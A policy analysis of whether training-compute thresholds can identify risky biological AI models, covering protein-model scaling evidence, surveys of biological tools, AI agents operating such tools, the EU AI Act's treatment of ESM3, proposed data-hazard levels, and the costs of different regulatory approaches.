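Most of the evidence that more compute makes models more capable comes from language models, so it may not apply to models that design proteins or interpret genomes. Before setting a compute threshold for a single field, Heim and Koessler would ask whether risk in that field rises with compute and whether there are few enough developers above the threshold for a regulator to handle.

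They were more doubtful about using a compute threshold for specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold 2 than for large models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, where they thought a threshold could make sense. They had very little research on scaling, but researchers have published more since.

### Where larger models do better

The best evidence for scaling comes from two families of protein models. EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*, describes a design test of one family, whose largest version has 98 billion parameters. The prompt fixes the positions of a few amino acids that are far apart in the protein's sequence but close together once it folds, and the model has to design a protein that fits. Larger versions solved harder prompts, and their advantage became clearer after alignment, which was further training on feedback about the models' own designs.

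The largest version of ProGen3, a protein model from the company Profluent, has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* (2025) reports that this version generated 59 per cent more distinct kinds of protein than a version with 3 billion parameters, and 198 per cent more than one with 339 million. The company also made some of the designs in the laboratory. Cells typically produced them about as well as natural proteins from the same family, regardless of the size of the version that designed them.

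The gains also shrank as the models grew. A ninefold increase in parameters, from 339 million to 3 billion, raised the number of distinct proteins by about 87 per cent. A further 15-fold increase raised it by only 59 per cent.

The full paper, *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, reports that larger ProGen3 models also improved more when trained on laboratory data. Profluent measured how well the models predicted protein "fitness", meaning how well a variant of a protein does its job. The correlation between the largest model's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.33 to 0.67 after training on a limited number of experimental results. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) finds that prediction error falls steadily with scale, and argues that existing protein models still need more training.

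These results suggest that compute matters in biology. But both companies have a commercial interest in showing that scale helps, and their tests measured scientific usefulness, not how much a model would help someone cause harm.

### Where data matters more

In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested whether more sequence data reliably improves these models. They compared 14 models trained by the same method on different yearly editions of a public database, from 2011 to 2024. They had each model rank protein variants by fitness, then compared the rankings with laboratory results for 213 sets of variants.

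The scores went up and down, falling between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38. When the researchers added a simple statistical model and gave it laboratory results for 10 per cent of the variants, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80 per cent it reached about 0.675. Those last two figures are probably too high, because changes at the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and the test data.

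For one well-studied bacterial protein, more sequence data did help, raising the correlation from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years. But results from a single laboratory experiment gave a correlation of about 0.6 whichever year's model the researchers started from, so one good experiment helped about as much as roughly a decade of growth in the database.

Spinner and colleagues varied the data, not the size of the model, so their study doesn't contradict the ProGen3 results. They also found no sign that protein models had run out of useful data. Their study shows that a developer can greatly improve a modest model by training it on a small amount of the right data, which adds almost nothing to its training compute.

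*Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* reports that the predictions of a 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3 were at first largely unrelated to measured fitness in five sets of protein variants. Training the model on small batches of laboratory results improved its predictions. The correlation rose with each round of training in three of the sets and dipped before rising in the other two.

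Compute is an even worse guide when the models do different jobs. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, compares AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, with RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 650 times as much as RFdiffusion's 2.14 × 10^20. Rivera thinks designing new proteins could create greater hazards than predicting structures, yet only AlphaFold 3 exceeded the 2023 order's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Rivera also points to GEMME, a model with only a handful of parameters, which ranked tenth of 72 on a standard set of fitness tests and beat some much larger protein language models.

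The two sets of findings are compatible. As with language models, more compute usually improves models within a family built the same way, but differences in data, method and task can easily outweigh its effect between families. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models of chemical molecules, where the apparent benefit of scale depends strongly on the task and how researchers measure success. A legal threshold has to apply across families, where compute is least informative.

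### Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models

Epoch AI produced the broadest recent survey of biological AI models in 2026 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Its researchers searched academic databases for papers introducing models released since about September 2024. They got roughly 34,000 results and used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details from the rest. The final database has 1,196 models, including some general-purpose ones. People checked every report of a safeguard but otherwise annotated only the 72 most notable models, so other entries may contain mistakes.

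Epoch AI could find or estimate training compute for only a small share of the models. The known values range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, a ten-million-fold difference. Epoch AI usually focuses on compute, but here it judged that data availability and quality limited progress more than compute did. It added that compute might matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. This informed judgement does not come from a test, but it agrees with the fitness experiments.

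The survey also found that developers had built 253 of the models, about a fifth, by fine-tuning an existing one. The most common starting point was ESM-2, which 58 of them used in various sizes. Fine-tuning creates a problem for any compute threshold. If a law counts only the compute used for fine-tuning, almost none of these tools will come near 10^23 FLOP. If it also counts the original training, every tool built on the largest ESM-2 starts just below that figure, regardless of what it does.

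Only 3.2 per cent of all the models have safeguards documented by their developers, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data or restricting who can use the model. The figure is 95 per cent among leading general-purpose models but 1.4 per cent among the rest. Only 2.5 per cent of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release, though many of these tools may be harmless enough not to need one.

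### Rating tools by what they can do

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, built an index to identify the riskier tools directly (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and narrowed them to 57 of the most advanced. They scored each of the 57 on capabilities that someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was, but not on its training compute.

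RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", the level of highest concern, and another 15 "Amber", which means the tool deserves a follow-up assessment. More than 60 per cent of the Red tools were open source. Zakaria points out that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute and public data, so controls designed for the largest AI models may not reach them.

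There is no public comparison of the compute used by the Red tools and by the others. Outsiders can't easily make one because, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index doesn't name the tools it rated. Keeping the names secret is sensible, since a public list of the most worrying tools could help people who want to cause harm. But this means the best available ratings can't yet confirm or refute the case for a compute threshold.

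Rivera thinks it is already clear enough that compute is "a poor proxy for risk" and recommends that CAISI work with biologists to define the capabilities that should trigger a review. A test based on capabilities would probably be better than one based on compute, but expensive to develop, because existing benchmarks don't measure danger.

Testing biological tools for dangerous capabilities can also be dangerous. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead points out that chatbot testers usually check whether the model will reveal something experts already know, whereas testers of a biological tool might have to design something new and harmful, then make it to see whether it works. Halstead recommends that governments start by regularly reviewing published evidence about existing tools. The RAND Europe index does something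 similar, without requiring anyone to design anything harmful.

### Few developers above 10^23, many below

Heim and Koessler's other question, about the number of developers, is easier to answer at the 2023 order's threshold. Halstead counted only three publicly known models above 10^23 operations in 2024: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica, Meta's language model for science. A regulator could easily have handled that many. The list is still short with AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 added.

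But the list is short because the threshold is far above the compute used to train most biological tools. To cover RFdiffusion, legislators would have to lower it to about 2 × 10^20. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, that much compute costs around $150, so almost any university laboratory could exceed the lower threshold. Universities develop the large majority of the models in Epoch AI's survey, and the tools in the RAND Europe index come from 76 countries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

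A training-compute threshold for biological models probably can't meet both of Heim and Koessler's conditions. If it is low enough to include the tools that experts worry about, it also covers much of computational biology, and raising it enough to make it manageable would leave those tools out.

The number of models above 10^23 will grow, though perhaps not very quickly. A separate Epoch AI analysis tracked the biological models with the most training compute at each date. It found that compute for the leading protein language models had grown roughly 3.7-fold a year since about May 2021, much slower than the 8- to 10-fold growth in Epoch's earlier study. For specialised tools, growth had slowed to about 2.2-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes 21 months for the language models and nearly three years for the specialised tools. These estimates are uncertain because fewer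 than half of the 361 models in the dataset had a compute figure.

### Do today's tools add much risk?

Some researchers doubt that there is much risk for regulators to detect with a threshold. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on language models and biological tools, and concluded that the available literature suggested neither posed an immediate risk. It also found that many of the studies were speculative or had weak or poorly explained methods.

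Rivera reports that some protein designers also say researchers often have to make and test many designs before one works. Halstead is more worried but agrees that most biological tools present limited risks. Halstead also notes that thousands of people could already make viruses without AI, so what matters is how much a tool adds to the existing danger.

The tools have improved since the 2024 review. Zakaria cites an experiment in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made working viruses from them. These viruses don't infect people, and the researchers were experts with a laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show that an amateur could make a dangerous virus. Rivera expects designs to become more reliable, which would reduce the laboratory testing needed.

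If the sceptics are right that today's tools aren't dangerous, the case for strict duties on developers is weaker. Any threshold is also harder to justify with evidence, because researchers can't yet find the level of compute at which tools become dangerous. A threshold would then be only an early warning, and its supporters would have to show that future dangerous tools are likely to need more compute than today's harmless ones. RFdiffusion and GEMME are reasons to doubt that.

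### General-purpose agents that operate biological tools

Biological tools have been hard for amateurs to use because choosing a suitable tool, preparing the data, running the software and interpreting the results takes knowledge of both biology and programming. An agent, meaning a general-purpose model that can carry out a series of steps with other software, might do much of this for them.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested agents built on seven leading language models. When the researchers asked which tool suited a particular function, many scored close to 80 per cent, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. The agents could also carry out basic tasks with two biological tools, but most weren't consistent, and giving them more biological information didn't reliably help.

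The results suggest that agents could make biological tools easier for non-experts to use, and Lee and colleagues call for more targeted tests of what the agents can design. Their study didn't test whether an amateur with an agent could produce anything harmful. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, often refused possibly dangerous tasks, or a filter blocked the request.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent combined with a biological tool may have capabilities that aren't apparent when evaluators test the two separately. It identifies two risks: people with little training might gain access to existing capabilities, and experts might achieve things they couldn't before. Until recently, most biosecurity assessments tested agents and tools separately, according to *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which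 introduces a benchmark for agents that use protein design tools.

Neither of the 2023 order's thresholds would have measured this risk. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a university trains a protein design tool with 2 × 10^20. Both are below the thresholds that applied to them, so neither developer would have had to report. Adding the two figures wouldn't help, because the tool increases the total by only 0.0004 per cent. Someone who connects the two models may not train anything, and so would have no training compute to report.

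The risk from a tool can also change after its release, even though its training compute stays the same. For example, a much better general-purpose model released two years later may help more people use a protein tool. A regulator that assessed the tool only once, when training ended, would miss this change.

Regulating the general-purpose model may be more practical, since far fewer organisations develop such models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the model in this example, and its developer would have to assess biological risks. The assessment would help only if the model had access to biological tools during testing. This approach would work less well for open models, whose safeguards users can remove, and it wouldn't address experts who can use the tools without an agent.

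### A study that could settle the question

RAND is probably best placed to test whether a biological compute threshold is useful, because it knows which tools are in the index. It could estimate the training compute of all 57 tools, count how many Red tools and how many others exceed each possible threshold, and publish the totals without naming any tool. Epoch AI adapted its survey categories from the index, so its data could supply some of the compute figures and help extend the comparison to newer tools.

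To show that compute predicts the ratings, a threshold would need to capture far more Red tools than expected by chance. If compute were unrelated to the ratings, a threshold that covered 10 of the 57 tools would include about 2.3 of the 13 Red tools on average (10 × 13/57). If it included eight, compute would clearly be informative, though the threshold would still miss five. With only 13 Red tools, a difference between three and four would mean very little. The observatory that RAND is building to assess new tools as they appear could eventually provide a larger sample.

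Researchers should also compare compute with other facts that are easy to check, such as what the tool does and whether its training data included viruses that infect people. A compute threshold might seem to work only because protein design tools are larger than other tools. If so, a regulator could ask whether the model designs proteins instead. The people rating the tools shouldn't know how much compute each one used, or they might rate large models as riskier because of their size.

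The ratings reflect expert concern rather than measured harm, so a second experiment would be worthwhile. Developers could train models of several sizes on the same data, then train models of one size on different data. They could test them all, with and without a general-purpose agent, on harmless tasks that require similar skills to the worrying ones. If size made the most difference, it would be worth reconsidering a compute threshold for biological models. If data or the agent mattered more, regulators would do better to ask developers what they trained the model on and which agents can operate it.

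## Can a law say reliably which models are biological?

A law whose coverage depends on training data needs a rule for counting that data. The 2023 order applied its lower threshold to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" but didn't define "primarily", and the Treasury's investment rule still uses the phrase. "Primarily" is clear enough for a model trained only on proteins, but much less so for models trained on a mixture of data or in several stages.

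### What "primarily" could mean

Meta trained Galactica-120B, a language model for science, with more than 10^23 operations. The training data included biological databases such as UniProt and RefSeq, but most of it was text. The order's lower threshold applies to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Epoch AI takes "primarily" to mean a majority, and concluded that the threshold probably didn't cover Galactica. Only sequences count, so a model could be trained on every published virology paper without being trained on any biological sequence data.

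A majority is the natural meaning, but the order doesn't specify what the developer should count. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model on 10 trillion tokens of text plus every known protein sequence. Epoch AI, which describes a similar case, estimated that the roughly 7 billion known sequences came to 1.4 trillion tokens, which would be 12 per cent of this mixture. That estimate assumes an average of 200 amino acids per sequence, but even at 300 the sequences would make up only 17 per cent. So the company could train on every known protein sequence without the lower threshold applying.

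If the whole run takes 10^25 operations, about 1.2 × 10^24 of them are used to train on proteins. That is 12 times the order's biological threshold and more than the total used to train the largest version of ESM3. Yet the company wouldn't have to report until the run passed 10^26 operations.

Other ways of counting the same data give very different answers:

| What the company counts | Biological share |
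|---|---|
| Tokens, one per amino acid | 12% |
| Tokens, with each protein written as DNA, one token per letter | 30% |
| Tokens processed, if training covers the proteins eight times and the text once | 53% |
| Examples, if the average text document has 2,000 tokens | 58% |
| Tokens in the final stage, if the company trains on the proteins last | 100% |

The DNA figure is higher because three letters of DNA encode one amino acid. The share of tokens processed is probably the best measure, because under the 6ND formula it equals the share of compute, which the rest of the test measures. But the company can still change the result by adding text. Adding enough to bring the protein share of a pure protein model below half would roughly double its training bill. For a model like the largest ESM3, that would add about $750,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Few developers would pay that just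 to avoid filing a report, but one that wanted its protein model to follow written instructions might add the text anyway.

Sequence data makes up a smaller majority of ESM3's training data than one might expect. About 63 per cent of the model's unique training tokens are amino-acid sequences. The rest describe the proteins' structures and functions, which is biological data but not sequence data. Some of the sequences are artificial, because the developers used a smaller model to generate new ones that would fit given structures. Natural sequences make up only about 51 per cent of all unique training tokens.

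A simpler rule would ignore the share of biological data and set a threshold for the compute used on biological data alone. At 10^23 operations, it would cover the company's mixed model. It would also cover any model trained with 10^25 operations if more than 1 per cent of its data was biological, but few companies train models that large. The company could no longer escape the rule by adding text, but it would still have to say how it had counted.

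### Whose compute counts after fine-tuning

The developers of Evo 2, a large genome model, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe later work in which some members of their group fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting sequences from such viruses, including ones it hadn't been trained on.

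Suppose a university similarly fine-tunes Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on 100 million tokens. This takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly a ninety-thousandth of the compute used in the original training run. The compute total is about 1/4,000 of the order's biological threshold if only the university's own compute counts, but more than 22 times the threshold if the original training counts too.

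The order's wording favours the second answer, because it refers to the compute used to train the model, whoever supplied it. But that answer would also cover a version of Evo 2 fine-tuned to design enzymes for washing powder. The first answer would miss a version that had regained abilities the original developers had tried to leave out. The EU's one-third rule for modified models would give the same result as the first answer.

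Neither way of counting compute distinguishes the virus model from the enzyme model. A law could instead require the original developer to report the large training run, and require anyone who modifies the model to report only if they add hazardous data. The law would have to define hazardous data, but most laboratories would not have to report.

The problem also arises in the other direction. Llama-molinst-protein-7b is a general language model that its developers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. Most of its training data across all stages is text, so Epoch AI doesn't count it as primarily biological. If only the fine-tuning stage counted, its data might qualify as primarily biological, but its compute would be very small. To cover a larger model of this kind, a regulator would have to count data from only the last stage but compute from every stage, and nothing in the order suggests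 doing that.

### ESM3 and the EU's opposite problem

A mixed model easily passes the test in the European Commission's guidelines, while a pure protein model probably fails it. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest ESM3 model took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is well over the guidelines' 10^23 threshold, but the test also includes generating language, images or video, and ESM3 generates proteins. Yet Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which lists the criteria for designation, gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs.

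Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act leaves more room than the guidelines do to count ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Under the Act, a general-purpose model displays significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. They think ESM3 plainly has the last feature. For the other two, they point to a recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. ESM3 can also do several tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure, labelling its function and designing a new one.

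The Act doesn't settle whether several tasks within one science count as a "wide range". Another recital gives text, audio, images and video as examples of flexible output, which suggests that legislators had broader models in mind. But a further recital lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks, and a protein model might contribute to that risk even if it produces no English text.

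Under the guidelines, ESM3 probably isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission chose language as a criterion because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the guidelines exclude models of physical systems as well as chess and weather models. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so the mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII doesn't by itself allow it to designate ESM3.

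They do make an important error about compute. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the figure for the smallest ESM3, but Hayes and colleagues report it for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. The open version has 1.4 billion parameters and processed about 320 billion tokens, so:

C ≈ 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (3.2 × 10^11) ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a thirty-seventh of the EU's lower threshold. The middle version, at about 2.5 × 10^22, is also below it. So the version that anyone can download meets neither the compute criterion nor the language one. Only the largest version meets the compute criterion, and users can reach it only through the developer's service, which has safety filters. This weakens the paper's case considerably, because the paper focuses on the open version as the easiest for a malicious person to copy.

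### The contrary reading, and four remedies

Melissa Hopkins, a health security policy adviser at Johns Hopkins, thinks the guidelines could already cover the largest ESM3 model. Hopkins (2025) points out in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that the guidelines require a model to "generate language" without specifying human language. ESM3 reads and writes strings of amino acids, whose order carries meaning much as the order of words does. The guidelines mention "natural language", but only in a list of examples that is not presented as complete.

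This reading is possible but strained. A chess model can also output its moves as a string of symbols that follows strict rules, yet the Commission excludes chess models. The guidelines' reasons for choosing language, especially its use in communication, also fit human language much better than protein sequences.

Hopkins's other route, the guidelines' exception for unusually versatile models, is more promising. Hopkins thinks a model that works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins could qualify, particularly because its output can be used in other biological tools. The route also doesn't depend on compute, so it could in principle include the open version. Hopkins wants the AI Office to publish guidance for biological models as a group, because case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and would miss models that nobody brought to the office's attention.

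Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences supports this argument somewhat, but less than it seems to. The reference would still have a purpose if pure protein models could never qualify, because a chatbot trained partly on proteins, like the company's mixed model, also handles biological sequences. The EU would treat that model as general-purpose, while the 2023 order would not have covered it below 10^26 operations. The largest ESM3 would probably have been covered by the order but not be general-purpose under the EU's rules.

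Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly, then designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. They consider this the easiest short-term option.
- It could revise the guidelines, by dropping the language criterion, adding an exception to it, or counting models that do many tasks within one field.
- The EU could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a risky model whether or not it is general-purpose.
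- It could use other laws, such as the controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, which don't currently list biological models, or the proposed EU Biotech Act.

Revising the guidelines would be quick, since the Commission can do it alone, but dropping the language criterion entirely could also bring in chess and weather models. Even if the largest ESM3 became a general-purpose model, it would be well below the 10^25 line for systemic risk, so its developer wouldn't have to assess biological risk unless the Commission also designated the model. Amending the Act would take longest but would fit the problem best, because the Commission could then examine a specialised model for its risks without first classifying it as general-purpose.

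The Act's research exemption would still limit all of this except the export controls and other separate laws. Hopkins reads the exemption as covering models developed solely for scientific research, a reading that excludes ESM3's commercial versions but could include many university models.

### Purpose and capability as tests

A law could classify models by the purpose their developers state instead of by counting data, as the senators' framework did with its list of sensitive fields. This is easy to check, because a regulator only has to read the developer's documents. But the developer could misstate the purpose, and a general-purpose model trained on a lot of biological data has no particular purpose to report.

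Lists of dangerous capabilities are closer to what regulators care about. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues adapt categories that US policy already uses for risky biological research, such as work that could make a pathogen spread more easily. They would give priority to capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic. They define biological models broadly, as those trained on substantial quantities of biological data or able to manipulate such data meaningfully. This definition avoids "primarily" and could cover a general-purpose model, but "substantial" and "meaningfully" are no easier to measure.

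They prefer capabilities to lists of named pathogens, though they accept that lists are easier to follow. A list can miss a new organism, or a dangerous trait moved from one organism to another. But biological models still lack safe, standard tests. Pannu and colleagues want harmless substitute tests, with the danger threshold agreed in advance. Until those exist, a capability list is better as a guide for evaluators than as a legal definition.

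### Classifying the data by hazard

The other approach is to judge models by how dangerous their training data is. *AI and biosecurity*, an August 2024 article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, proposed that US regulators evaluate two groups of models before release. The first is models trained with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological data. The second is models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that isn't widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread.

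This handles the mixed-data problem well, because it depends on the amount of biological data rather than its share of the total. But no known biological model comes near the compute figure, so in practice the rule would cover models almost entirely through its test for sensitive data, for which the article gives no minimum compute. The article also warns that developers can fine-tune open models cheaply. Within weeks of the original Evo's release, other scientists had added data on human viruses to it, though the viruses were from a benign family.

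The 2026 paper by Bloomfield and colleagues turns "sensitive data" into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data (simplified) | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove their identity |
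| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Officials approve each use |
| 4 | Data on changes that enhance such traits, for virus families that could cause human pandemics | Users go through advance screening |

The levels govern who may use data, and the paper doesn't propose them for defining models. But a legislator could easily borrow them, for example by requiring a report from anyone who trains a model on data at level 3 or above. The university that fine-tuned Evo 2 might then have to report, depending on its data, while the enzyme designers wouldn't. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a related article, links the idea to an appeal that more than 100 researchers endorsed after the 2025 Asilomar conference.

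Some evidence supports the levels' assumption about how the data matters. When ESM3's developers tested leaving out viral data, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for others. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological tools will continue to need large biological datasets, so data should remain a relevant test for some time.

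There is less evidence for the higher levels. They are based on the assumption that laboratory data on what a virus does is more dangerous than its sequence alone, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness using only sequences. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels will need revising.

The wording isn't ready for a statute either. The paper criticises earlier US research policy for asking scientists what was "reasonably anticipated", which people judge differently, yet it uses the same phrase to define its own levels. It recommends that an independent Pathogen Data Board replace such judgements with named virus families, data types and quantities. The restrictions would also lift for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. A law that used the levels would therefore need to specify whether a model's status depended on the data's level during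 training or later.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data proposal with a January 2026 framework from NTI, a US security organisation, which would restrict access to biological tools according to each tool's risk. The framework addresses the tools directly, but someone must first assess their risk, and good tests for that are lacking.

### What an auditor could check

| Test | What the auditor checks | Available before training? | Main weakness |
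|---|---|---|---|
| Share of biological data | Dataset records and training logs | Yes | Depends on the counting rule, and added text lowers it |
| Stated purpose | The developer's documents | Yes | The developer writes them |
| Type of output | The model's design, later confirmed by running it | Yes | The EU's version probably leaves out protein models |
| Capabilities of concern | Test results | No | Few standard tests |
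| Hazard of the data | Dataset records and access logs | Yes | Older public data may have no access logs |

A model's type of output is the easiest criterion to verify, but it indicates almost nothing about biological danger. Of the criteria that do indicate danger, data hazard is the most practical, provided that the law names the data precisely. For new data under the proposed levels, an auditor could check who had used the data without relying on the developer's word, because the organisation holding it would keep tamper-resistant records of its use.

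It is harder to check whether a developer has used older data. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data, and many viral sequences are already public, so a developer could download them and leave them out of its records. An auditor with access to the model might still find signs of this. If the model wasn't trained on viral proteins, as its developer says, it should do about as badly on them as the filtered ESM3 did. A much better score wouldn't prove that the developer had lied, because the model might have generalised from other proteins, but it would justify demanding the training files.

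## How many developers each approach reaches, and at what cost

Checking a developer's records takes time, so a regulator's workload depends on how many developers a law covers. A regulator could probably inspect the training records of 15 large companies each year, but not those of a thousand university laboratories. The workload for developers matters too, because a duty that a large company barely notices can take a small team months to meet.

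### Counting models above 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI keeps a list of publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2025 it had 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had built 19 of them, but the developers also included start-ups such as Mistral and Inflection. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

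These figures are rough because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimated some models' compute from their benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also found 22 other models that might be above 10^25 FLOP, so the true count could have been as high as 55.

In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the researchers projected the number of models above each line in four steps:

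1. They projected the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on hardware, the computing power each dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario it grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. They assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest run much as they were from 2010 to 2024, after adjusting for how many they expected near the top.
3. They extrapolated the number of notable models released each year, which grows by 18 per cent a year in the median scenario. "Notable" models include those that are highly cited, widely used or the best at some task.
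4. They drew that number of models at random from the distribution and counted how many were above each line.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative (investment levels off) | About 10 | 61 |
| Median (trends continue) | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive (investment booms and spreads) | About 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26. If the number above 10^26 grew steadily between Epoch AI's median figures, it would reach about 118 by then, which is within the forecast range. But both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

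The median projection of 30 for the start of 2027 may be too high. It assumes that leading companies will keep increasing their training compute, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This evidence comes from only one company, and a full count would need figures that most developers keep private.

The number of developers will also grow more slowly than the number of models. The mid-2025 list had 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, 235 models would mean about 85 developers, and probably fewer, since the same companies release new models every year. Slower growth in developers limits the total burden of duties that each developer performs only once, such as writing a safety framework. But Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants as one, so a law that required a report on each variant would produce more reports than the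 number of models counted here.

### What a compute threshold costs developers

The best official estimate of the work a compute threshold would create is in the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register, which puts it at 5,000 hours a year in total for between zero and 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. At an assumed $100 an hour, the total would cost $500,000, less than 1 per cent of Heim and Koessler's estimate for the cost of the chips in a single training run of 10^26 operations.

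That estimate covers only reporting. Testing models, protecting weights and hiring auditors cost much more. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* still calls the Illinois law "not a particularly burdensome bill", partly because it applies only to the largest developers. That judgement may not apply to a smaller company just above a threshold. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar warned that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects, which may have no sales to pay for compliance.

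A regulator could visit every company above 10^26, but their compute is harder to count than it was a few years ago. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the questions a law has to answer, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a developer restarts a failed run from an earlier point, and whether all the compute used to run a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. States could answer differently, so the same model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

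### What the EU's high-risk rules cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2023, appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, checked 106 business systems against the draft law. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk but couldn't classify the other 40 per cent, so the high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

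The Commission also estimated that compliance would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, which it assumed would cost about €170,000 to supply. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost. But a study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. If company B had no such system, setting one up could cost more than building its applicant-ranking tool. A large software company that already had one would pay much less.

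The retailer would have costs too. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost each organisation using a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If a thousand retailers used B's tool, together they would spend €5 million to €8 million a year, far more than B. So the total cost of an application-based rule depends heavily on the number of deployers, who have no obligations under a compute threshold.

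All these estimates predate the final law and its 2026 amendments. Nobody can yet compare them with actual costs, because the duties for Annex III systems don't start until December 2027. They also cover systems, so converting them into a number of firms would require a count of the AI systems on the market.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules can be considerably more burdensome than rules for developers because they cover so many more organisations. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other important services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert. The bill exempted small businesses from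 its rules for deployers, but many medium-sized ones would have had to comply. The EU's exemptions for AI that plays a limited role avoid some of this burden, though companies still have to work out whether they qualify.

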